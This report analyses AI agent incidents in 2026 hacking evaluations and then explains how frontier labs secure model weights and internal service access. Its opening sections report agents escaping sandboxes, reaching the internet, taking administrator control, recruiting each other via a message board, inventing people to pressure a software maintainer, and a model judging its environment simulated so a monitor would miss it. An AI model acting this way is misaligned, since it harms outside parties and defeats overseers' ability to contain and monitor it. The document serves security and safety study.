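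Some outside evidence on how the agents behaved comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It counts about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack, which agents joined despite recognising that it was outside their task. The three researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI set the scope and could redact their report. They did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or confirm the company's account, so the account of the missed alerts depends on OpenAI's word. That account is more believable because it is unflattering to the company.

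Letting every sandbox reach the store, a service with its own internet connection, was a more important failure than the individual flaws in the store. Repairing those flaws achieved very little. OpenAI closed the route that agents had used to become administrators, but they were back on the internet about a day after the tests resumed. They did this partly by using flaws unknown to the store's developer, which nobody could have repaired in advance. OpenAI has since cut the store off from those sandboxes, and it acknowledges in its report that blocking direct internet access isn't enough when agents can get online through something else.

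Inside OpenAI's network, the agents also exploited more ordinary mistakes. On 19 July they used a publicly known flaw in a machine's operating system. In a separate test that day, agents running another model found key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the store that anyone on the network could read, and used it to make themselves administrators. The Hugging Face credentials had been exposed by that site's users, not by OpenAI.

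The missed warnings most clearly pass the causal test. If the on-call staff had stopped the test on 27 June and kept it off until they understood what was happening, the agents would not have been running in July. The same is true of 5 July, when responders knew agents had taken over the store. But the people leading that response didn't know about the message board or what it meant, although colleagues had seen it in late May. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to act earlier.

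These tests ran without monitors that might have caught the agents. OpenAI already had a system that checks a model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes as it works), but had used it mainly on internal coding agents. The company says the version it runs now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI has improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, so catching it is an easy test.

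In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' propensity to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can drop more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get, instead of the sparse instructions it gives research models. If a hundredfold reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, seven would have remained, and it took only one to find the credentials. But the agents drew each other in through the message board, so a much smaller number might never have formed a group.

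### Internet access on purpose

On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations.

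In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who approve changes to the project. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases human vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, prevented it.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and so that the test would show what a capable attacker could do. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse, as was common in such tests.

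All seven models had this access, but five of them never went out of bounds in their combined 44 runs. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The comparison is rough because some agents reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent. A weaker model may also stay within bounds only because it can't think of a way to leave them. Still, a difference of this size is hard to attribute to the environment.

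AISI's own practices contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond the exercise's scope, though agents also misbehaved in runs with sound instructions. AISI did not monitor the tests in real time, and it admits it was slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. Tighter limits on which sites the agents could reach would probably have prevented the attacks.

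The decision to leave access open was a cause under the causal test. But it was a considered decision, and calling every decision that turns out badly an operational failure would make the claim that such failures cause incidents true by definition. The AISI case shows that a model can cause an incident using access it was supposed to have.

### Mainly operations, or mainly alignment?

The dispute is hard to settle because the chance of an incident is the product of two probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that a test run has an open route to outsiders' systems, and *q* the chance that the model misuses such a route. The chance of an incident in any one run is then *p* × *q*. If *p* is 1% and *q* is 20%, a thousand runs will produce about two incidents. Cutting *p* to 0.1% has the same effect as cutting *q* to 2%, and if either were zero there would be no incidents, so it makes no sense to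 ask which of the two is mainly responsible.

AISI in effect set *p* to 100%, so its results measure *q*. Anthropic wrongly thought *p* was zero. The calculation did not hold for OpenAI's agents, because they found openings that nobody had left for them. A model that is good at finding flaws raises *p* as well as *q*.

People who think the problem is mainly operational can point out that a company can check *p* before a test starts, while nobody knows how to measure *q* reliably. Anthropic audited Mythos 5 before release but did not foresee this behavior. On this view, any capable model will sometimes look for a way around a hard task, so companies should make sure that the model can't reach anybody. If this view is right, incidents will occur mostly in loosely contained tests and will stop when companies seal those tests, whichever model they are testing.

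The record so far fits this fairly well. All the incidents happened during hacking exercises in which the developers' usual safeguards were off, and Anthropic's very large search of its transcripts found no others of similar severity. When Anthropic tested its live monitors on the recorded incidents, they reliably caught the behaviour.

If the problem is mainly alignment, sealing environments will only delay incidents. Agents need access to other systems to be useful, and customers will give them access to email, code and company databases. If this reading is right, different models will behave very differently in the same environment, new incidents will occur by a different route after each repair, and incidents will eventually occur in ordinary use, where the agent has legitimate access and nobody has misconfigured anything.

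Good evidence supports the first of these predictions, and some evidence supports the second. When Anthropic recreated the main features of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The agents that got back onto the internet after OpenAI rebuilt its package store fit the second prediction. As for the third, neither AISI nor Anthropic has reported comparable behaviour in ordinary use, and Anthropic considers it unlikely there.

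A badly aligned model can also weaken the controls around it. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads transcripts after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. The protection a company gets from such a monitor therefore depends partly on the honesty of the model being monitored.

Operational mistakes can make a model behave worse too, and this happened in all three cases. Opus 4.7 and Anthropic's research model looked elsewhere after they had trouble reaching their practice targets. AISI's faulty prompts made an exercise look impossible. At OpenAI, the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Broken tasks therefore increase *q*, which the people who set up tests can address without retraining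 a model.

Operational security failures can cause AI incidents. They explain the break-ins through Irregular's environments better than misalignment does, since a simple check would have prevented every one. In OpenAI's case the two explanations are more evenly balanced, because staff missed several chances to stop the agents, but the agents were actively looking for a way out. If models keep getting better at finding flaws, fewer environments will contain them, and alignment will matter more relative to operational security.

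Finding out why the models behaved as they did would take a different kind of investigation. METR, the independent evaluation group that organised the outside review at OpenAI, wants investigators to be able to remove parts of a model's training data and see whether the behaviour changes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. Meanwhile, both companies are working on both problems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI has tightened security on its research network, paused some training for two weeks and is changing how it trains models.

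### Anthropic's six measures

In early April 2026, before any of this became public, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's systems, and Anthropic reassigned staff to support it. The company was worried that Mythos had become worth stealing, that its own use of AI agents had outgrown the usual ways of controlling access, and that it was adding new machines faster than it could secure them. Anthropic lists six results, most of which would have been relevant to OpenAI's incident, as the table shows.

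| Anthropic's measure | Closest weakness in the OpenAI incident |
|---|---|
| Fewer human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data | Only a loose match: credentials on a machine that agents had taken over gave them access to 956 stored secrets |
| Computing clusters that block all outbound traffic by default | Sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could get out through the package store |
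| Internal services that verify each other's identity before communicating | Many sandboxes used a single shared credential |
| Retirement of legacy configurations and shared internal services | One store served many sandboxes, and the June takeover went through a legacy part of it |
| Tighter isolated environments for workloads | Agents took control of the machine underneath a sandbox |
| More detailed monitoring of each machine | Agents worked inside OpenAI's research systems for days before the alert that stopped them |

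None of the six would have prevented the incidents at Irregular, because they apply to Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic says its effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies. It has dealt with evaluations separately since July. Outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now check that the environment is sealed before each evaluation, and Anthropic's own tests run with a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen.

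Anthropic completed most of the work on the six measures before the July incidents, so the measures were not a response to them, although the company says the incidents made the work more urgent. It is hard to tell how much the work achieved. Anthropic says it reduced the number of accounts with standing access, but it hasn't said how many had that access in April or how many have it now. It also hasn't said how many shared services it retired or how many remain.

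## Which people need access to model weights, and how is it granted?

Very few of the people who work on a model need to read its weights. Reading them means opening the files that contain them, and anyone who can do that can usually copy them. Running the model means sending it text and getting text back, while the weights stay on the server. Many jobs fall in between, because people start a program that reads the weights but don't handle the files themselves.

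| Work | What the person does | Who or what has to read the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Chooses data and settings, starts the run, watches the measurements | The training program, which also writes new weights; a person only for rare faults |
| Inference engineering | Makes the model run faster on the company's chips | Programs that load, compress and convert the weights |
| Interpretability | Studies the calculations inside the model | The researcher's own code, often in full |
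| Evaluation | Gives the model tests and scores its replies | Only the program that runs the model |
| Cluster administration | Repairs machines and updates their software | Nobody, though administrators often have the power to do so |

An inference engineer can do much of their work on a dummy model, which has the same dimensions as the real one but random weights. This works because the speed of the calculation depends mostly on the number of weights rather than their values. Testing whether compression has harmed the model's answers requires the real weights, but a program can compress them, run the test and report the score without giving the engineer access to the original or compressed weights.

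Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, doesn't require researchers to hold the weights either. In its full 2024 report on weight security, RAND suggests offering them two narrow services. One runs the researcher's input through the model and returns the result. The other takes the researcher's corrections to that result and works backwards through the model. Such services need careful design, because even one that returned only a single weight per request could let a user collect the whole model by calling it repeatedly.

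Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a model reaches its answers, are the hardest to serve this way. They need the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, and these can reveal its weights. Much of a language model consists of steps that multiply a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W* to get a new list, *y* = *Wx*. If *x* has 10,000 entries, a researcher who records 10,000 sufficiently different inputs to that step and their outputs can solve for *W*, apart from rounding errors.

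Popular interpretability software gives its users all the weights, which RAND notes is incompatible with its recommendations. RAND suggests that interpretability researchers either run any code they like on a server that lets very little data out or work freely in a room whose computers have no outside connection.

Cluster administrators can often read the weights and run the model, though their work requires neither. An administrator who repairs a server usually has full control of it, including any copy of the weights in its memory.

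Evaluators mostly need to run the model. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, outside evaluators do this through an API, which lets other programs send requests to a model. Contractors who rate a model's answers can also use an API.

People can misuse this kind of access too. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and use models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. One of the models, Mythos Preview, was accessible for about two weeks without filters against biological misuse. The episode may overlap with the unauthorised use that Bloomberg reported that month. Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of finding out, and nobody took any weights.

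### Finding everyone who can reach a copy

A company that wants fewer people to have access needs a list of those who have it now, and the obvious list is usually too short. Suppose a group with 12 members can open the folder that holds a model's weights. One member is itself a group of 90 engineers. Three administrators can add anyone to either group, including themselves. Six people run the backup system and can restore the folder to any machine. Four more can change the code of the program that loads the weights. If nobody appears twice, 114 people can reach the weights.

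To find everyone who can reach the weights, the security team works backwards from each copy. It lists the accounts that can read the copy, then the accounts that can take over any of those, for example by resetting a password. It repeats the second step until no new accounts appear. Attackers and security teams both use BloodHound, a free program that security testers released in 2016, to map such routes through Microsoft's directory software.

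The team also has to find copies that everyone has forgotten. RAND mentions checkpoints left over from training and copies that researchers meant to keep only briefly. It also cites Uber, which kept backups of its user databases in a less secure environment, where attackers found them. A security team can look for stray weights by comparing hashes, but compressing or converting a file changes its hash, so the team should also search for very large files that nobody can explain.

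Once the list is complete, the team can remove unused permissions. Access logs show who has opened the weights in, for example, the past 90 days, and most of the others will not notice losing access. The few who need it only rarely, such as to rebuild the system after a fire, can request it when the need arises.

The company then stores the weights in fewer places. It makes sense to do this before tightening approvals, because strict rules for one copy don't protect another. At SL3, the grade meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, RAND would require several people to approve each new full copy, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. RAND points out that companies can't protect their research know-how in the same way, because some of it is in people's heads.

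RAND's SL3 also limits how many people have access to the weights. Up to 100 could run their own code on the weights on a system that restricts how much data comes out, up to 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 could make copies. Some of the experts RAND consulted insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

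RAND argues that better-designed services ease the conflict, because researchers who can work without reading the weights don't need to be on the access list. This is convincing for evaluation and most inference engineering, but less so for interpretability, where the restrictions would slow the research.

### Access that expires

The people who remain on the list don't need access all the time. Under just-in-time access, they have only the right to request it. An engineer investigating why a model won't load might request read access to that model for two hours and give the reason. The access system checks that the engineer is eligible, collects any approvals and issues a credential that contains an expiry time. The server that holds the weights checks this time whenever the engineer makes a request. It must also close any open connections when the credential expires, or the engineer could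 keep one running for days.

Anthropic described how it grants access to weights in a May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections, the safeguards it introduced that month for its most capable models. An employee who needs access logs in with a physical security key, writes a justification and gets approval from a second person. The access ends automatically after a period that the report doesn't specify. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic added that users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour.

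An access system can fail, perhaps because of the same fault the engineer wants to repair. On 4 October 2021, a faulty command during maintenance cut Facebook's data centres off from the internet and left engineers without the tools they would normally have used to fix the problem. The company had to send people to the data centres, where physical security slowed them down. The outage lasted about six hours.

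Companies therefore keep an emergency route, often called a break-glass account. A sensible design splits the credential between two safes with different keyholders, alerts many people when someone uses it, and replaces it afterwards. The company also has to test the account from time to time. RAND includes emergency access and password recovery among the routes that attackers look for because companies often neglect them. At SL5, its highest grade, RAND would forbid alternative routes to the keys, so a company that lost its keys could not read its own encrypted weights.

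### A second person

Under two-person authorisation, a request takes effect only after a second person approves it. This stops an intruder with one stolen account, or a single dishonest employee, from reaching the weights alone.

The approver has to understand the request and feel free to refuse it. A junior engineer is unlikely to refuse a request from the boss. Approvers can also get too many requests. If forty people each make five a week, that is 200 a week, and a person who has approved hundreds of reasonable requests will probably stop reading them. A company can test for this by submitting requests that should be refused and counting how many are approved.

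The rule needs to cover software too, because someone who can change the access system's code without anyone else's approval can give themselves permission. RAND recommends that at least two people approve any update to sensitive code, and it warns about features such as "force submit", which let a programmer skip the review. At SL4, it also recommends waiting at least 24 hours before a change to the code that handles weights takes effect. Otherwise, an intruder who controlled several employees' computers could propose and approve a change overnight. As of May 2025, Anthropic required additional reviews for some changes to the relevant code repositories and used Claude to help review routine changes.

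A reviewer also has to check afterwards that the person did only what they had asked to do, by comparing the stated reason with a log of their activity. The company needs to keep this log where neither the requester nor an administrator can edit it. If an engineer asked for two hours to repair one model and then opened three others, the reviewer should ask the engineer why.

Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by employees and models. Its offline monitoring, which reviews activity after the fact, still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a commentary on a personal website.

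### How much the risk falls

To illustrate what these changes can achieve with invented figures, suppose a company has 300 accounts with standing access to weights. It replaces them with 40 accounts that each have access for five hours a week, and later adds a second approver from among the same 40 people. Each account has a 0.1% chance per year of being taken over by an intruder, independently of the others.

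| | 300 standing accounts | 40 temporary accounts | 40 temporary accounts with a second approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account-hours of access per year | 300 × 8,760 = 2,628,000 | 40 × 5 × 52 = 10,400 | 10,400 |
| Accounts an intruder needs | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Yearly chance of losing that many | About 26% | About 4% | About 0.08% |

The chance that one account stays safe for a year is 0.999. The chance that all 300 stay safe is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%, so the chance of at least one compromise is about 26%. The same calculation for 40 accounts gives about 4%. The chance of at least two compromises among the 40 is 1 minus the chance of none (0.999⁴⁰) and minus the chance of exactly one (40 × 0.001 × 0.999³⁹), or about 0.08%.

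Account-hours fall about 250-fold, but the chance of at least one compromise falls only six- to seven-fold, because an intruder who has taken over an account can wait for the engineer's next session or request access in the engineer's name. Shorter access helps mainly against an intruder who has stolen a temporary credential and has to use it before it expires.

The 0.08% is also a best case, because an intruder with one account might fool an honest approver. If approvers would accept a well-written false request one time in five, the chance that this works is 20% of 4%, or 0.8%. That is ten times the chance of compromising two accounts, so a company gains more from making approvers careful than from adding a third person to the process.

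Having fewer accounts may make each one a bigger target. In 2022 only four engineers at the password manager LastPass had the keys to its customers' backups. An attacker targeted one of them, broke into the engineer's home computer through outdated media software and recorded the master password as the engineer typed it. If this kind of targeting tripled the risk to each of the 40 accounts, the chance of at least one compromise would be about 11% instead of 4%, still well below 26%.

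The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. Most companies route all logins through one system, and an intruder who controls that system can pose as both the engineer and the approver. Hacktron's researchers did something similar when a flaw in OpenAI's sign-on system let them impersonate employees. If the shared login system has a 0.5% chance per year of being compromised, the total chance that an intruder can satisfy the two-person rule rises from 0.08% to about 0.58%. Adding more approvers would hardly reduce that chance, because the intruder could pose as them too.

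The same problem arises when one administrator manages both people's accounts, because someone who can reset both passwords, or register new security keys for both people, can act as both. To limit this, the server that holds the weights can check the approver's security key itself instead of relying on the login system. The company can also bar account administrators from approving requests, and block newly registered keys from being used for weight access for a day or two.

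### Proving who is at the keyboard

Approval is worth little if the wrong person is using the account. A fake login page can collect a password, and it can just as easily ask for the six-digit code on the employee's phone. It then passes both to the real site within seconds. A hardware security key prevents this, provided that the company doesn't also accept weaker methods. It works as follows:

1. When an employee registers the key with a website, the key creates two linked numbers. The private number never leaves the key, and the website stores the public one.
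2. At each login, the website sends a new random number, called a challenge.
3. The browser adds the address of the page that the employee is actually visiting, and passes everything to the key.
4. The employee touches the key, which uses the private number to sign the challenge and the address.
5. The website uses the public number to check the signature, and also checks the challenge and the address.

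If the employee is on a fake page, the browser reports the fake page's address. The key has no private number for that address, so it can't produce a signature that the real site would accept, even if the employee doesn't notice that anything is wrong.

There is good evidence that hardware keys protect against phishing. In 2022, attackers sent text messages with links to fake login pages to employees of two American technology companies, Twilio and Cloudflare. The attackers got into Twilio's systems and reached some customers' data. At Cloudflare, three employees entered their passwords, but the attackers could not log in without the employees' hardware keys. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and the companies may have differed in other ways. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring hardware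 keys in early 2017.

A hardware key verifies the user only at login, so an intruder can still take over the session by stealing its token, as Hacktron's researchers did. RAND therefore recommends that employees use the key again before any sensitive action if more than a short time, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last check. Anthropic rejects requests to operate on its most sensitive resources if they come from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid, so a thief would have to work from inside those locations.

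Employees also lose their keys, and an attacker could pose as an employee who needs a replacement. In 2023 attackers reportedly got into the casino company MGM Resorts by phoning its IT help desk and pretending to be an employee. A company can give everyone two keys at the start and require anyone who loses both to collect new ones in person.

Managed devices are computers that the company configures and controls. Each has its own credential, ideally in a chip that prevents copying, and the server checks both the device and the person. Anthropic allows only approved managed devices on systems that contain weights, and only pre-approved software on employees' devices. These rules would have blocked the route into LastPass, where the engineer's home computer was running other software, but they would not have stopped Linwei Ding, who copied Google's documents on his own work laptop.

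### Hiring and screening

A hardware key and a managed laptop show that the person at the keyboard is probably the one the company hired, but not who that person really is.

In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American firm that trains people to recognise scams, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer for its internal AI team. The applicant had passed four video interviews and a background check, which found nothing because the applicant was using the stolen identity of a real American with a clean record. KnowBe4 noticed the problem when malware began loading on the new employee's laptop. It says the employee accessed no data, partly because new employees start with very little access.

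In 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Koreans work remotely for more than 300 American companies under false identities. She kept the companies' laptops running in her home while the workers controlled them from abroad, so each employer saw its own managed device logging in from an American address. A helper like her can also touch a hardware security key whenever the worker needs it.

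The workers mostly want salaries, which help to fund the North Korean government, though some have stolen data and demanded money for it. There appears to be no public case of one of them reaching a frontier model's weights. A company can keep most of these workers out by meeting each new employee in person, comparing their face with their identity documents, and handing over a laptop and hardware key at the same meeting. It can also make new staff wait some months before requesting access to weights.

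Meeting people in person is harder for a company that lets them work from anywhere. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), argues that protecting know-how from the most capable states could require intensive vetting and limits on remote work and travel, which it describes as major trade-offs for the organisation.

Identity checks don't stop someone who applies under their real name. RAND describes how intelligence services can train people for sensitive jobs long before they apply. A service that places one person in a company could place two, who could then approve each other's requests. Recruiting an existing employee may be easier than people assume, because the recruiter can lie about who they are. The recruiter might tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast about a plan to slow it down.

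To catch such people, RAND recommends background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or other sensitive systems. It cites a US Department of Defense finding that in almost 40% of cases that ended in a conviction, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This figure is less useful than it sounds because it doesn't show how many innocent employees behaved the same way.

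Screening employees for spies mostly flags innocent people, because spies are so rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 employees work secretly for a foreign state, and a screening method finds nine of them but also wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It will flag about 209 people, of whom 200 are innocent. This may be tolerable if the company uses the result to begin a discreet inquiry, but removing everyone who was flagged would damage the careers of those 200 people.

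The burden can also fall unfairly on people from particular countries. Nationality is a poor guide to who will spy, although companies have reason to worry about foreign governments putting pressure on emigrants and their relatives. Among RAND's examples of spies, Ana Montes passed American secrets to Cuba because she opposed US policy in Central America, and Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, said he spied for money. From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department ran a campaign against Chinese economic espionage called the China Initiative. It ended the campaign after several cases against academics collapsed, and admitted that it had helped create a perception of bias against people with ties to China.

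US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. A fairer approach is to apply the same screening to everyone with the same access, explain adverse decisions and allow appeals. Two-person authorisation and expiring access are fairer than screening because they don't depend on guessing who is disloyal. Relying on them also reduces a company's need to investigate its employees' private lives.

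### What the companies report

Anthropic has published the most about these controls. In July 2023, it said in *Frontier Model Security* that it was putting two-party controls in place. *Activating ASL3 Protections*, from May 2025, lists two-party authorisation for access to weights among more than 100 security controls. According to the July 2026 edition of its *Transparency Hub*, Anthropic protects its models with two-party controls, multifactor authentication and a check of each user's right to access them.

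Anthropic does not claim that these controls would stop every insider. Its ASL-3 standard covers threats from employees who have no access to systems that process weights. It excludes "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines as anyone who has persistent access to those systems or can request temporary access. Anthropic therefore gives no assurance about the people who can use two-party control to reach the weights. The control probably makes theft by one of them harder, but in February 2026 Anthropic still described them as out of scope and said that defending against them would take more investment than it had made so far.

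In May 2025, Anthropic also said it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Every exception to two-person authorisation lets one person act alone, so the number of exceptions matters as much as the rule. Anthropic hasn't published that number. It reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security and related roles, just above the 5% that RAND suggests for SL3.

In June 2024, OpenAI described an internal service, AccessManager, that sent access requests to designated approvers. More than one person had to approve access to storage that contained weights, and permissions for sensitive resources expired unless renewed. This account is now more than two years old. In an earlier statement, quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said it offered outsiders its most capable models through an API to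 keep control of the weights.

Google DeepMind has published more about its security goals than about its actual practices. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set out a series of security levels, one of which would prevent anyone outside a core research team from accessing raw weights on their own, except where the business needed it. The inclusion of that level doesn't mean Google had reached it.

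Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published how many people can read their weights or request access to them, or any outside test of their approval systems. In May 2024 RAND said companies had not widely adopted any of its priority measures, including cutting the number of people authorised to access weights, although all were feasible within a year. By July 2026 RAND thought most frontier developers "might already be implementing" measures like those in its lower security levels.

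The number of people with access also depends on other companies. Under RAND's SL3, no third-party service would have access to the weights, but Claude runs on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Anthropic's own service. Anthropic requires such partners to have equivalent controls, including approval of access and protection against insiders. A complete list of the people who can reach Claude's weights would include any administrators at those companies whom the controls don't block.

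## How do internal services and AI agents prove who they are, and what may they reach?

Programs open model weights far more often than people do. A program can't touch a hardware key or answer a colleague's questions, so the controls on human access don't work for programs. Each program has an automated account and usually proves its identity by sending a token or an API key with every request.

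### Why automated accounts pile up

Much of the work at an AI company runs in pipelines, chains of programs that start automatically. A pipeline that tests a new checkpoint every night might fetch the weights, read the test questions, reserve chips, write the scores to a database and post a summary in a chat channel. It needs a separate credential for each of these five systems. The engineer who builds it might give all five credentials broad permissions so that nothing fails overnight, then paste them into a configuration file. A colleague who wants a similar pipeline might copy the file, including the credentials.

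No one is responsible for removing credentials when the pipeline that used them falls out of use. When an employee leaves, HR tells IT, which closes the account, but no one sends a similar notice for a pipeline. Its account may still be in the name of someone who left two years ago, and the people who inherited the system can't tell what would break if they deleted it. Engineers also tend to avoid setting expiry dates, because anything that still depends on a credential stops working when it expires.

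*Standardized machine identity* (2025) counts more than ten types of bot account in GitLab, which many companies use to store code and run pipelines, and finds that different teams manage them under inconsistent rules. It proposes a single type that can't create further accounts of its own kind. Tokens on the free version would have to expire, but paying customers could still choose ones that don't, which suggests that customers value not having to replace them.

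Reliable counts of automated accounts are hard to find. Published figures, often dozens of machine accounts per employee, mostly come from firms that sell tools for managing them. Academic work on leaked credentials is sounder but older. In 2019, researchers at North Carolina State University searched a snapshot of 13% of GitHub's open-source repositories and nearly six months of new public code. They found leaked keys in more than 100,000 repositories, and thousands of new keys appeared every day. No frontier AI company appears to publish a count of its own automated accounts. In July 2026, agents read 956 secrets inside OpenAI, which gives some idea of the scale, though the secrets came from only part of the company's systems.

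AI agents add more keys to protect. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that a long-lived API key is often the fastest way to get an agent working. People then leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, where anyone who can read the file can use the key.

### Trusting any caller inside the network

Some internal systems require no credential and accept any request from inside the company's network. Their designers assume that the firewall, which filters traffic between that network and the internet, keeps outsiders out. A weight store built this way might accept requests from every machine whose network address begins with 10.4.

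A network address doesn't reliably identify a program, because cloud software moves programs between machines all day. The address the inference service used this morning may belong to an intern's experiment this afternoon. Access rules based on addresses also don't stop an intruder who is already inside the network, as the agents that took over OpenAI's package store were from the start.

NIST has advised against this kind of trust since 2020, under the name "zero trust". Despite the name, services still end up trusting each other, but not because of where a request comes from or who owns the computer that sent it. *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023) applies the idea to software made of many small services. It assumes that attackers can always breach a network's outer defenses and that one already has. A service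 should therefore encrypt every connection and check which program is calling and what that program may do. If the program is acting for a person, the service should also check who the person is and whether they may use the requested data.

A company with hundreds of services can't rely on every team to write these checks correctly. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend a service mesh, which places a small relay program beside each service. All the service's traffic passes through the relay, which makes the checks, so programmers can't forget or skip them. Butcher works for Tetrate, which sells service mesh software, but the argument also holds for free versions.

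They advise keeping the firewall. Some regulations, such as the card industry's rules for payment data, still require network controls, and a request's origin is useful evidence of risk even if it proves nothing. They recommend keeping the network rules fairly loose and stable, and writing the detailed rules in terms of which service may call which. Otherwise somebody has to rewrite the firewall rules every time a program moves.

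Anthropic follows this approach by requiring internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. These checks identify programs, not employees or customers, and use cryptographic proof. Anthropic describes the requirement in a single line, without naming the method or the share of services that comply, so its systems may differ from the standard arrangement.

### One request to the weight store

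An evaluation job might have to test checkpoint 12 of a new model. Its loader reads the checkpoint from the weight store and runs it, and its test program sends the questions and scores the replies.

In the old arrangement, all evaluation jobs share one token that an engineer created last year, so both the loader and the test program have it. The loader sends the token to the weight store, which finds it on a list and returns the checkpoint. The store would return this or any other model to any program with the token, on any machine. The test program could therefore fetch the weights, although it never needs them. If the checkpoint is later found somewhere it shouldn't be, the log shows only that "evaluation" read it, as it did several hundred other times that week.

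The new arrangement replaces the token with a certificate, a signed statement that links a program's name to a public number. The program holds the matching private number, much as a hardware security key holds one for a person.

1. Every machine runs a small identity program. When the machine starts, this program proves to a central issuer that the machine belongs to the company, for instance with a key stored in a chip on the circuit board.
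2. The loader starts and requests a certificate, without sending any password. The identity program asks the operating system which process made the request, which account it runs under and which software package it came from. Gathering this evidence is called attestation.
3. The identity program compares the evidence with a list that the company drew up in advance. If it matches the entry for "evaluation-loader", the issuer signs a certificate in that name, valid for an hour. The private number never leaves the machine.
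4. The loader connects to the weight store. Each side presents its certificate and uses its private number to sign part of the exchange, so a copied certificate is useless alone. When someone visits a website, usually only the site does this. The two-way version is mutual TLS, after Transport Layer Security, the standard that encrypts most web traffic.
5. The store looks up what "evaluation-loader" may do. The rule lets it read checkpoints marked for testing, but not released models, and it can't change anything. The store returns checkpoint 12 and records the loader's name in the log.

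The test program gets a certificate in a different name, so the store refuses it. The exchange also lets the loader confirm that it has reached the real weight store. Otherwise, an intruder could set up a fake store and feed the loader tampered weights.

Ideally the store would repeat the whole check for each request, but Chandramouli and Butcher consider this too slow. They accept one check per connection and recommend closing connections after a short time, either when the certificate expires or after as little as 15 to 30 minutes. The rules can be very narrow. In one of their examples, a service may only read from another, and only from a single public section.

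Attestation shows which program is running but not whether it is safe. If somebody added malicious code to a library that the loader uses, as happened with LiteLLM, the company might approve the new package without noticing, and the store would still accept the loader. An intruder with full control of the machine can also falsify the evidence, because it comes from the operating system. Service-to-service authentication therefore depends on isolating each program from the machine it runs on, and OpenAI's agents have broken such isolation.

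### Ninety days or an hour

A thief who steals a 90-day token at a random moment in its lifetime has an average of 45 days left to use it, compared with 30 minutes for a one-hour token.

Short lifetimes matter most for credentials that leak into logs, backups or public code, because usually nobody finds them straight away. A 90-day token found three days after its creation has 87 days left, while a one-hour token would have expired almost three days earlier. The Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's agents found on the web would almost certainly have expired before July if they had lasted only an hour.

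A thief who is prepared can copy a large amount of data before a one-hour certificate expires. Copying one terabyte over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, if nothing limits the transfer. An intruder who stays on the machine can keep getting new certificates, because the identity program supplies one every hour to any program that passes for the legitimate one. Expiry also doesn't help when the thief has the issuer's signing key and can make new credentials at will, as hackers did with a stolen Microsoft key in 2023.

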